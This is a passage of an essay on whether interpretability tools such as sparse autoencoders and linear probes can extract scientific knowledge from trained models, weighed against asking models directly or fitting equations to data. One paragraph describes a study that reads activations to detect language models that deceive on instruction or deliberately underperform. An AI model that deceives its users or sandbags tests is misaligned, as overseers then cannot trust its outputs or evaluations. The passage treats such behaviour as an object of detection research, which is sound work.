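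The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoders' design and training. Autoencoders with a penalty on their codes agreed more than a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Longer training also increased agreement, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group appeared in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them because they are active less often. The labels of unstable features were also more likely to mention fragments of words (39%,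 compared with 11% for stable features).

Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every run. The autoencoders seem to have divided that region differently each time, much as two people using axes at different angles would record different coordinates for the same chair on a floor. Someone who finds an unstable feature may therefore have found a real region but divided it arbitrarily.

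A practical response is to train several autoencoders and trust the features that recur. Good performance doesn't make this repetition unnecessary, because autoencoders can behave alike without having reproducible features, according to the full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). But repetition multiplies the computation needed to recover features. Training ten versions of Gemma Scope would take about one and a half times as much computation as training one of the models it covers. Recurrence also doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, since a feature for the word "trainers" might well recur in an untrained network too.

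### Signs of a rule that don't cause it

Researchers usually test whether a model relies on something by changing that thing and watching the output. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that this test can mislead. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training data. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which satisfy only the first rule.

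All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their accuracy did not show which rule they would follow on new ones. In some models, however, the attention on familiar strings tracked the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. These models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on later strings where the two rules gave different answers. No one-layer model had this attention pattern, and none learned the nesting rule.

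The researchers then removed the attention patterns by forcing the models to attend equally to all earlier positions. This made models with one version of the pattern worse at following the nesting rule, as expected, but made models with another version better at it. In the second group, the pattern had therefore hindered the behavior it predicted. On familiar strings, the intervention lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

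An intervention that has no effect on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use something, because the model may have a backup that works only on familiar inputs. The result also shows that a pattern can be a useful sign of what a model has learned without being part of how the model applies it. However, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues knew both rules in advance and could compare hundreds of models, which a biologist with one large model and no idea of the rule couldn't do.

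### The link to the world

Understanding a model completely would not tell us whether the world works the same way. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, calls this problem link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to explain. One example Sullivan gives is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 simulation of segregation, which anyone can follow. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The coins end up segregated. This shows that mild preferences could produce segregation, but not that they did in any real city. Finding that out required evidence about where people choose to live, which researchers collected only years later.

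Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to read:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already knew that the appearance of a mole is a good guide to whether it is cancerous, so the link is strong.
- One, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients and predicts 78 conditions. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors often test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests was a poor guide to who would develop it. The model may thus have been tracking doctors' decisions as well as disease.
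- One guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but it also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for such pictures. Sullivan considers this link very weak.

Sullivan concludes that weak links limit understanding more than unreadable networks do. This challenges microscope AI, because reading a model more closely doesn't supply evidence about the world. But reading can show that a proposed link is wrong. In another of Sullivan's cases, a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Someone who learns this knows not to use the network to study wolf anatomy. The discovery about grooming counts against the hormone theory in the same way.

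Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest how to get from a model to a property of the data. In a traditional statistical model, each part has a meaning. They use data on Portuguese school students, for whom a simple model predicts the mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese, x:

$$\text{mathematics grade} = 10.46 + 0.77\,(x - 12.55).$$

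The 0.77 means that students with one more point in Portuguese have about 0.77 points more in mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the students' recorded attributes has a lower average squared error (8.9 instead of 16.0), but none of its individual weights has a meaning like this.

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend asking about the network as a whole. Let m(X) be its prediction for a student with attributes X. If these predictions are close to the true averages for such students, then averaging them over the students who have the same Portuguese grade gives

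$$\mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p = x] \approx \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p = x],$$

where X_p is the Portuguese grade and Y is the mathematics grade. The right side is a fact about students, so researchers can estimate how uncertain it is. The average has to cover combinations of attributes that really occur, because the network's guesses about impossible students say nothing about real ones.

They also call it hopeless to analyse single elements of a network, since networks spread information over many units. That now looks too strong, because when Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's features for Texas with features for California, the model named California's capital. But the demand for a measure of uncertainty still applies to features, and few of the findings described so far included one. Such a measure would need to show how much a finding would change with new data, a new training run and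 a new dictionary.

### Why the data may not contain the cause

Freiesleben and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, their method reveals only associations. The hospital example shows why. In the invented figures below, age affects both how often doctors test people and who develops diabetes, but testing has no effect on diabetes.

| Age group | Testing | People | Develop diabetes |
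|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Often | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Older | Rarely | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Younger | Often | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Younger | Rarely | 800 | 40 (5%) |

Of the 1,000 people whom doctors test often, 17% develop diabetes, compared with 8% of the 1,000 whom they test rarely. A model that doesn't have people's ages will predict diabetes better if it uses the number of tests, and researchers who look inside it will correctly find that it does. The association is real, but testing people less would not prevent any cases.

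If the records include age, researchers can correct for it by calculating the risk within each age group and then averaging over the whole population:

$$P(\text{diabetes} \mid \text{do}(\text{test often})) = 0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125.$$

The "do" means somebody sets the amount of testing instead of observing it. The answer for rare testing is also 0.125, so the apparent effect disappears. An experiment that randomly assigned people to frequent or rare testing should give about the same result.

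The correction fails if the records don't include age or anything that reveals it. The same records could then have come from a world in which testing raises the risk from 8% to 17%. A perfect predictor would be identical in both worlds, so no one could use a transparency tool to tell which world it came from. Data from experiments, such as Upworthy's headline tests or the gene-silencing data, can solve this problem. Language models also learn from text that reports experimental results, though somebody already knows those results.

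### Should models learn explanations from the start?

Philosophers of science use the example of a flagpole to show that a fact can predict something without explaining it. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and anyone who knows one length can work out the other. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but not the reverse. A model can learn to predict each length from the other without representing which explains which.

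Posner and colleagues discuss this example and argue that people can't count on extracting explanations after training. They want developers to build what they call mechanistic world models, which would have to organise what they learn as explanations. Such a model would contain variables that describe a system, a library of reusable mechanisms, and a structure that assigns mechanisms to variables. For instance, one mechanism might take two masses and a distance and return a force. The model could then apply it to the planets and to Jupiter's moons without learning it twice. Training would minimise a sum of three terms,

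$$\Omega_p + \Omega_c + \sum_{e} L_e,$$

where Ω_p penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, Ω_c encourages different systems to share mechanisms, and L_e is the prediction error in environment e.

Nobody has built a complete model of this kind. Posner and colleagues list ten methods that each provide some of the parts, and they accept that ordinary predictors might develop some of the same properties through scale alone. The orbit experiment is one of their main pieces of evidence, but Liu and colleagues later got a clear representation of force from an ordinary transformer, mainly by shortening the history it used. So choices made before training matter, but explanation doesn't necessarily have to be part of the training objective.

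An explicit library of mechanisms would remove much of the doubt about what a model contains and what it uses, but it would help less with confounding. If the hospital records leave out age, "testing causes diabetes" is a simpler mechanism than one with an unrecorded common cause, so a preference for simplicity would lead to the wrong answer. Posner and colleagues also want their models to propose experiments, which could correct such mistakes, but they say researchers have hardly explored this part.

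Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a similar assessment in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, which looks at foundation models for structured data such as tables, graphs and time series. They found no validated way to turn what these models capture into explicit rules or equations that other people could rely on. The successes they found were narrow, such as recovering laws of force from networks with strong assumptions built in. They propose changing a model's inputs in controlled ways and compiling its responses into rules with stated conditions. They say researchers should then check separately whether each rule matches the model, whether it matches the real mechanism, and whether it still holds when someone intervenes.

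Their conclusion is about general methods, so individual successes don't contradict it. The theorem about knots did start from a network trained on a table of invariants, but people did most of the work.

### Are cheap hypotheses enough?

A finding about a model can be useful even if it isn't knowledge about the world yet. Sullivan suggests treating the patterns in Deep Patient as hypotheses for further research, and Goodfire describes its Alzheimer's work with Pleiades similarly. If hypotheses are easy enough to produce, it may not matter that most of them are wrong.

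The saving depends on the cost of testing. If each hypothesis costs g to produce and v to test, and a share p of them are true, then a perfect test would give an average cost per true finding of

$$\frac{g + v}{p}.$$

Suppose a hypothesis costs 10 cents, a test costs $1,000, and one hypothesis in 20 is true. Each true finding then costs about $20,000, almost all of it for testing. Raising the share of true hypotheses to one in ten would save about $10,000 per finding, while producing the hypotheses for free would save only $2. This is a good reason to compare the model's features with those of an untrained network and repeat the training before any laboratory testing, even though these checks make each hypothesis more expensive.

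Real tests also give wrong results. Gao and colleagues warn that when researchers try many candidates, some will look valid by chance. If 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and a test passes 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, about 40 true and 48 false hypotheses will pass, so more than half of the apparent discoveries will be wrong. A second test of the same quality on new data would leave about 32 true hypotheses and two false ones.

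The case for using easily generated hypotheses is therefore strongest where they are also easy to test. Movva and colleagues could check their claims about headlines against clicks that Upworthy had already recorded, and a computer could check about three million cases of the conjecture about symmetric groups. But confirming a virus in a bacterial genome takes laboratory work, and a useful test of fragment length in Alzheimer's disease might need nearly 400 people. In fields like these, if 19 out of 20 hypotheses were wrong, testing them would be expensive even if reading the model cost nothing.

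## Is opening a model better than asking it, or than analysing the data directly?

A hypothesis that comes from inside a model takes as much work to test as one from anywhere else, so opening the model is worthwhile only if it produces better hypotheses than other methods do, or produces them more easily. People can also ask a language model directly, or fit simple statistics to the data without using a large model. Asking was a weak alternative when Hubinger described microscope AI in 2020, since GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but by late 2026 it was a very strong one.

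### Asking for the answer

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known claim that even approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to find, is an example of what asking a model can produce. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that earlier attempts got stuck on the limitations of two known codes, which are systematic ways of representing information with built-in redundancy, and that the AI discovered a new code that avoids those limitations.

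The result is knowledge in the sense used here, because specialists can check the proof and use the theorem without the model. The AI wrote the argument out, so nobody had to examine the model's activations to find it. Two days before recommending the talk, Aaronson announced that AI had also proved the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture, a problem in the theory of quantum computing.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well asking a model works in theoretical physics, using 50 unpublished problems from specialists. Each has an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem concerns a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, so the solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and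 write a program to solve them. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and other tools, answered 98% of the problems correctly at an average cost of under $3 each.

Without the web or the background papers, it still got 92% right. Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked, because some of the specialists had used AI tools while solving their own problems, but they conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the field's literature. If so, the models' parameters store a large body of knowledge that people can use just by asking a well-posed question. These models started out as predictors, but their developers also trained them in other ways, so the result can't be credited to predictive training alone.

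Asking a model still leaves people with the work of interpretation. After three hours, the talk about Unique Games hadn't reached one of the proof's main steps. Experts were also preparing new accounts of the proof, which Aaronson hoped would be easier to follow than the AI's. A talk abstract in Aaronson's *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026) describes the write-ups of several such proofs, all released on one day, as not "especially readable to human mathematicians". But these experts at least have a complete argument in words and symbols to work from, while someone who finds an unexplained feature in a protein model starts with a list of proteins.

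Checking a result is also easier in mathematics than in almost any other field, because a computer can often verify a proof. In physics, Chandra and colleagues could grade the answers because the specialists had already solved the problems. Someone with a new problem would have to check the $3 answer, and an expert's time would probably cost far more.

Longer projects cost more. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on physics research from start to finish, reports that GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged $26.91 and 1.73 hours per task. One task in twenty cost more than $90. That is still cheap compared with a researcher's salary, but some work with transparency tools is cheap too. In a study of speeches, Movva and colleagues paid $1.29 for 15 hypotheses that held up. The main attraction of asking a model is that it gives the answer in a form people can already use.

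Agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics when Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026. They attribute this to the fact that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in the scientific process, after somebody has built a theory, chosen a good question about it and turned the question into a calculation. Asking a model therefore has much the same limitation as probing it, since both require people to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require this, although people still have to recognise what is interesting in its output.

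### What a model encodes but doesn't state

People can't ask ESM-2 or Evo 2 what it has learned, and AlphaZero could show them a strong move but not the idea behind it. An agent can answer questions about proteins or chess, but its answers would come from the literature or its own analysis, not from what ESM-2 or AlphaZero had learned.

Language models may also encode facts that they fail to state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this idea a definition that researchers can measure. For a given question, they take every pair of one correct answer a and one plausible wrong answer ã. A scoring method S gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs in the right order:

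$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer. Another, which worked best, is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations as it processes the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

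One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows the scores from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
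| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

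This is good evidence that a model can encode more than its output shows, but it helps less with making discoveries. The probe could pick out "Volvo Buses" only because the researchers had put it on the list. When they used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the missing correct answers, it rose to 32.0%. Most of the gain therefore depended on already having the answer. For a question nobody has answered, researchers would need another source of good candidate answers, and the probe could then help them decide which to test first.

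Later studies mostly find a gap between what models encode and what they output, but they differ on its size and cause. *LUMOS* (2026) describes this "expression gap" as a consistent finding of the probing literature, but adds that such studies rarely check what the model saw in training.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, think that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from some premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time, yet a linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model therefore appears to encode far more than its answers show.

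But the model's preference for "yes" was stronger when the conclusion was valid. Villuri and colleagues subtracted its score for "no" from its score for "yes", and this difference reached 0.89 without any probe. The differences ranked the cases in roughly the right order, but "yes" outscored "no" in every case. Raising the threshold for a "yes" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Including four worked examples in the prompt did about as well, mostly by shifting the threshold in the same way. The probe's advantage over the output probabilities also shrank as models grew, from 0.076 for the smallest to 0.008 for one with 8 billion parameters.

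A misplaced threshold can't explain the result of Gekhman and colleagues, though, because their measure depends only on the order of the answers. Adding the same amount to the model's preference for "True" on every answer wouldn't change that order. The two studies also used different kinds of question, since a model has to recall who wrote a book but can work out whether a conclusion follows from the premises it is given.

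In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations did about as well as probes on the model's own, probably because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts but none for mathematics.

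So people can probably reach some knowledge only by opening a language model, but the best evidence is for facts such as who married whom, which Wikidata already lists. The experiments also used models with at most about 9 billion parameters, apart from a check by Ashuach and colleagues on one with 32 billion. It isn't clear how much knowledge remains hidden in the far larger models that people now ask for proofs.

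Opening a model has a clearer advantage when the model may be holding back an answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among several decoys. The method gives a model a question with candidate answers and reads from its activations which candidate it recognises as correct. Recognition stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 in models that followed instructions to deceive or had been trained to underperform. When developers had removed the knowledge, recognition fell to the level of a question the model had never been able to answer. The method needs the right answer among the candidates, so it suits checking a model's honesty better than learning something new.

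Access is also a practical obstacle to opening a model. Anyone can ask GPT-6 Astra a question, but only OpenAI and those it gives access can read its activations. Everyone else can only open models with published parameters, which are often weaker. One of these, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 54% of the physics problems in the test by Chandra and colleagues.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

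A simple tool for opening a model may work as well as a sophisticated one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained five ordinary kinds of classifier directly on a Gemma 2 model's activations, and another classifier on up to 128 features from a sparse autoencoder. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns, so there was reason to expect the autoencoder to help, especially with little data.

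They wanted to know whether adding the autoencoder would help a researcher who already had the five ordinary methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and measured its performance on another, so that the autoencoder wouldn't get credit for tasks where it happened to do well in the final test. With plenty of data, this procedure chose the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the autoencoder also didn't improve average performance when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with an ordinary linear probe, the autoencoder did worse when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed from the training ones.

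In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call their new view "substantially more negative" than what they had posted a few months earlier. They also suspect that the accuracy of an autoencoder's reconstructions is a poor guide to its usefulness on such tasks.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion after trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds that were not in the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder must have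 discarded some of the relevant information. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority but kept autoencoders as one of its tools.

Peng and colleagues reply that researchers in these tests already know which concept they are looking for, such as basketball players or harmful requests, and can train a probe for exactly that. An autoencoder has no natural advantage here, because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. In the successful cases, such as the study of headlines, researchers are trying to find the concept. It may be a familiar one that they don't know is relevant. For example, a researcher may not suspect that surprise is associated with clicks.

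Peng and colleagues also point out that mistakes matter less in discovery than in detection. An autoencoder feature for surprise that misses half of the surprising headlines is a poor detector. But someone who reads the feature's examples and thinks of surprise can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder.

This distinction fits most of the evidence, but discovery does not always require an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues first used autoencoders to find unexpected flaws in datasets, which is a search for something unknown, and then found that simpler methods gave similar results. Smith and colleagues quickly noticed from autoencoder features that formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, differed between their harmful and harmless examples, but they think they could have found this without an autoencoder, given more time. The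 best evidence for Peng and colleagues' view is still the comparison by Movva and colleagues, in which the autoencoder produced nearly twice as many hypotheses that held up as the next best method did.

### Leaving the model out

Sometimes an equation fitted directly to the data is enough. The planets are a good example because a large model failed on them. The table lists four planets' average distances from the sun and the time each takes to orbit it.

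| Planet | Distance r (Earth = 1) | Period T (years) | r to the power 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 11.87 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 29.45 |

If T is proportional to some power of r, Mercury and Saturn are enough to estimate the power:

$$\frac{\ln(29.45/0.241)}{\ln(9.537/0.387)} = \frac{4.806}{3.204} \approx 1.50.$$

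This is Kepler's third law. A planet on a circular orbit accelerates towards the sun in proportion to r/T². Since T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to 1/r², which is how Newton's force of gravity depends on distance. Four numbers and a line of algebra therefore give a relationship that Vafa, Chang and colleagues could not get from a transformer trained on millions of simulated orbits.

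The comparison makes the equation look better than it should, because people had already made all the difficult choices. Astronomers had turned positions in the sky into distances from the sun, and somebody had to think to compare those distances with the orbital periods. A computer can search through formulas quickly, but it needs the right quantities to put in them.

Direct analysis is therefore hard to beat when people have measured a few quantities and suspect they are related. It is also a good first check on a larger model. Adding up the effects of two genes predicted their combined effect better than all seven deep-learning models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested. But headlines and photographs don't come with a short list of quantities, so somebody has to work out which ones matter.

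A model can help narrow down what to measure, even if nobody uses it afterwards. That was the main use of the knot network and Pleiades, and both groups of researchers could then do without the model. Whether training a model is worthwhile depends on how many candidate properties there are. Ordinary statistics might have been enough for a dozen knot invariants, as Davis argued, but would be much harder to apply to all the properties a headline might have.

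### Can better understanding compete with agents?

Microscope AI was a proposal for advanced AI in general, not only for science. Hubinger said that perhaps the biggest question about it was whether it could do what people want from such AI. It can't control a robot's fingers, and it can't make millions of small decisions, since someone would have to pay a person to make each one.

Hubinger's case for microscope AI depends on using it for a few large decisions, such as those made in running a company or directing a research programme. Paying a person to make these decisions adds little to the cost, so improving that person's understanding might be enough. Some customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, for instance because people find it easier to negotiate with another person. Microscope AI might also teach people how to build other systems safely, and those systems could do the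 jobs that microscope AI can't.

Olah, who inspired the proposal, was more doubtful. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he mostly agreed with Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and expected agents to be more competitive by default. He put most of his hope in other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for problems before its release. He still had some hope for microscopes because he thought the machine-learning community might come to value understanding more. Hubinger added that if the leading group of developers had excellent transparency tools and a long lead, it might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time.

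Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* set out a broader challenge. The most convincing reply would be a result that people needed and could get only by opening a model. The chess concepts from AlphaZero come close, since the grandmasters could not have asked AlphaZero for them, but nobody needed them urgently. The protein and genome models have so far produced hypotheses rather than confirmed discoveries.

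Events since then have mostly supported Olah's doubts. Agents now solve hard problems in mathematics and physics, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind still makes a complete account of a model's internals its main aim. Hubinger's point about large decisions has held up better, at least in physics, where Chandra and colleagues think that human experts still have to choose the questions. But those experts can improve their understanding by asking a model, so Hubinger's argument supports keeping people in charge of decisions more than it supports any particular way of informing them.

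Even so, safety is the strongest reason to open a model instead of asking an agent. Hubinger wanted to avoid building systems that pursue goals, and an agent that spends hours on a physics problem is such a system. People can check a proof without trusting the agent that produced it, but they can't check advice about a merger or a government policy in the same way, and they might reasonably want to know how the agent reached it. Opening a model for that purpose is closer to the auditing that Olah favoured than to learning about the world.

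### Choosing a route

The best place to start depends mainly on how precisely people can state their question and how they could check an answer.

| What people want | Where to start | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or a well-defined calculation | Ask a language model | Nobody can check the answer |
| A relationship between a few measured quantities | Fit an equation to the data | The important quantity isn't among them |
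| To detect a known property in a model's activations | Train a plain probe | There are no labelled examples |
| To find which properties of many texts go with an outcome | Use a sparse autoencoder, then test its suggestions on the texts | A simpler method finds the same ones |
| Patterns that a protein, DNA or chess model has learned and experts haven't | Open the model | Testing the patterns costs too much |
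| To find out whether a language model is withholding an answer | Read its activations | Nobody can supply plausible candidates |

The case for opening a model is strongest in the fifth row, where asking the model isn't possible and a list of known properties can't include what experts have missed. Validation also tends to take the most work there, except in games, where a strong program can evaluate a new idea immediately.

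The routes also overlap more than they did in 2020. AI agents now experiment on neurons in models and test feature labels. A biologist could ask an agent to investigate why a feature in ESM-2 responds to runs of alanine. The agent might do much of the work of interpreting the model, but the biologist would still need a laboratory to test whether its explanation was true of real proteins.
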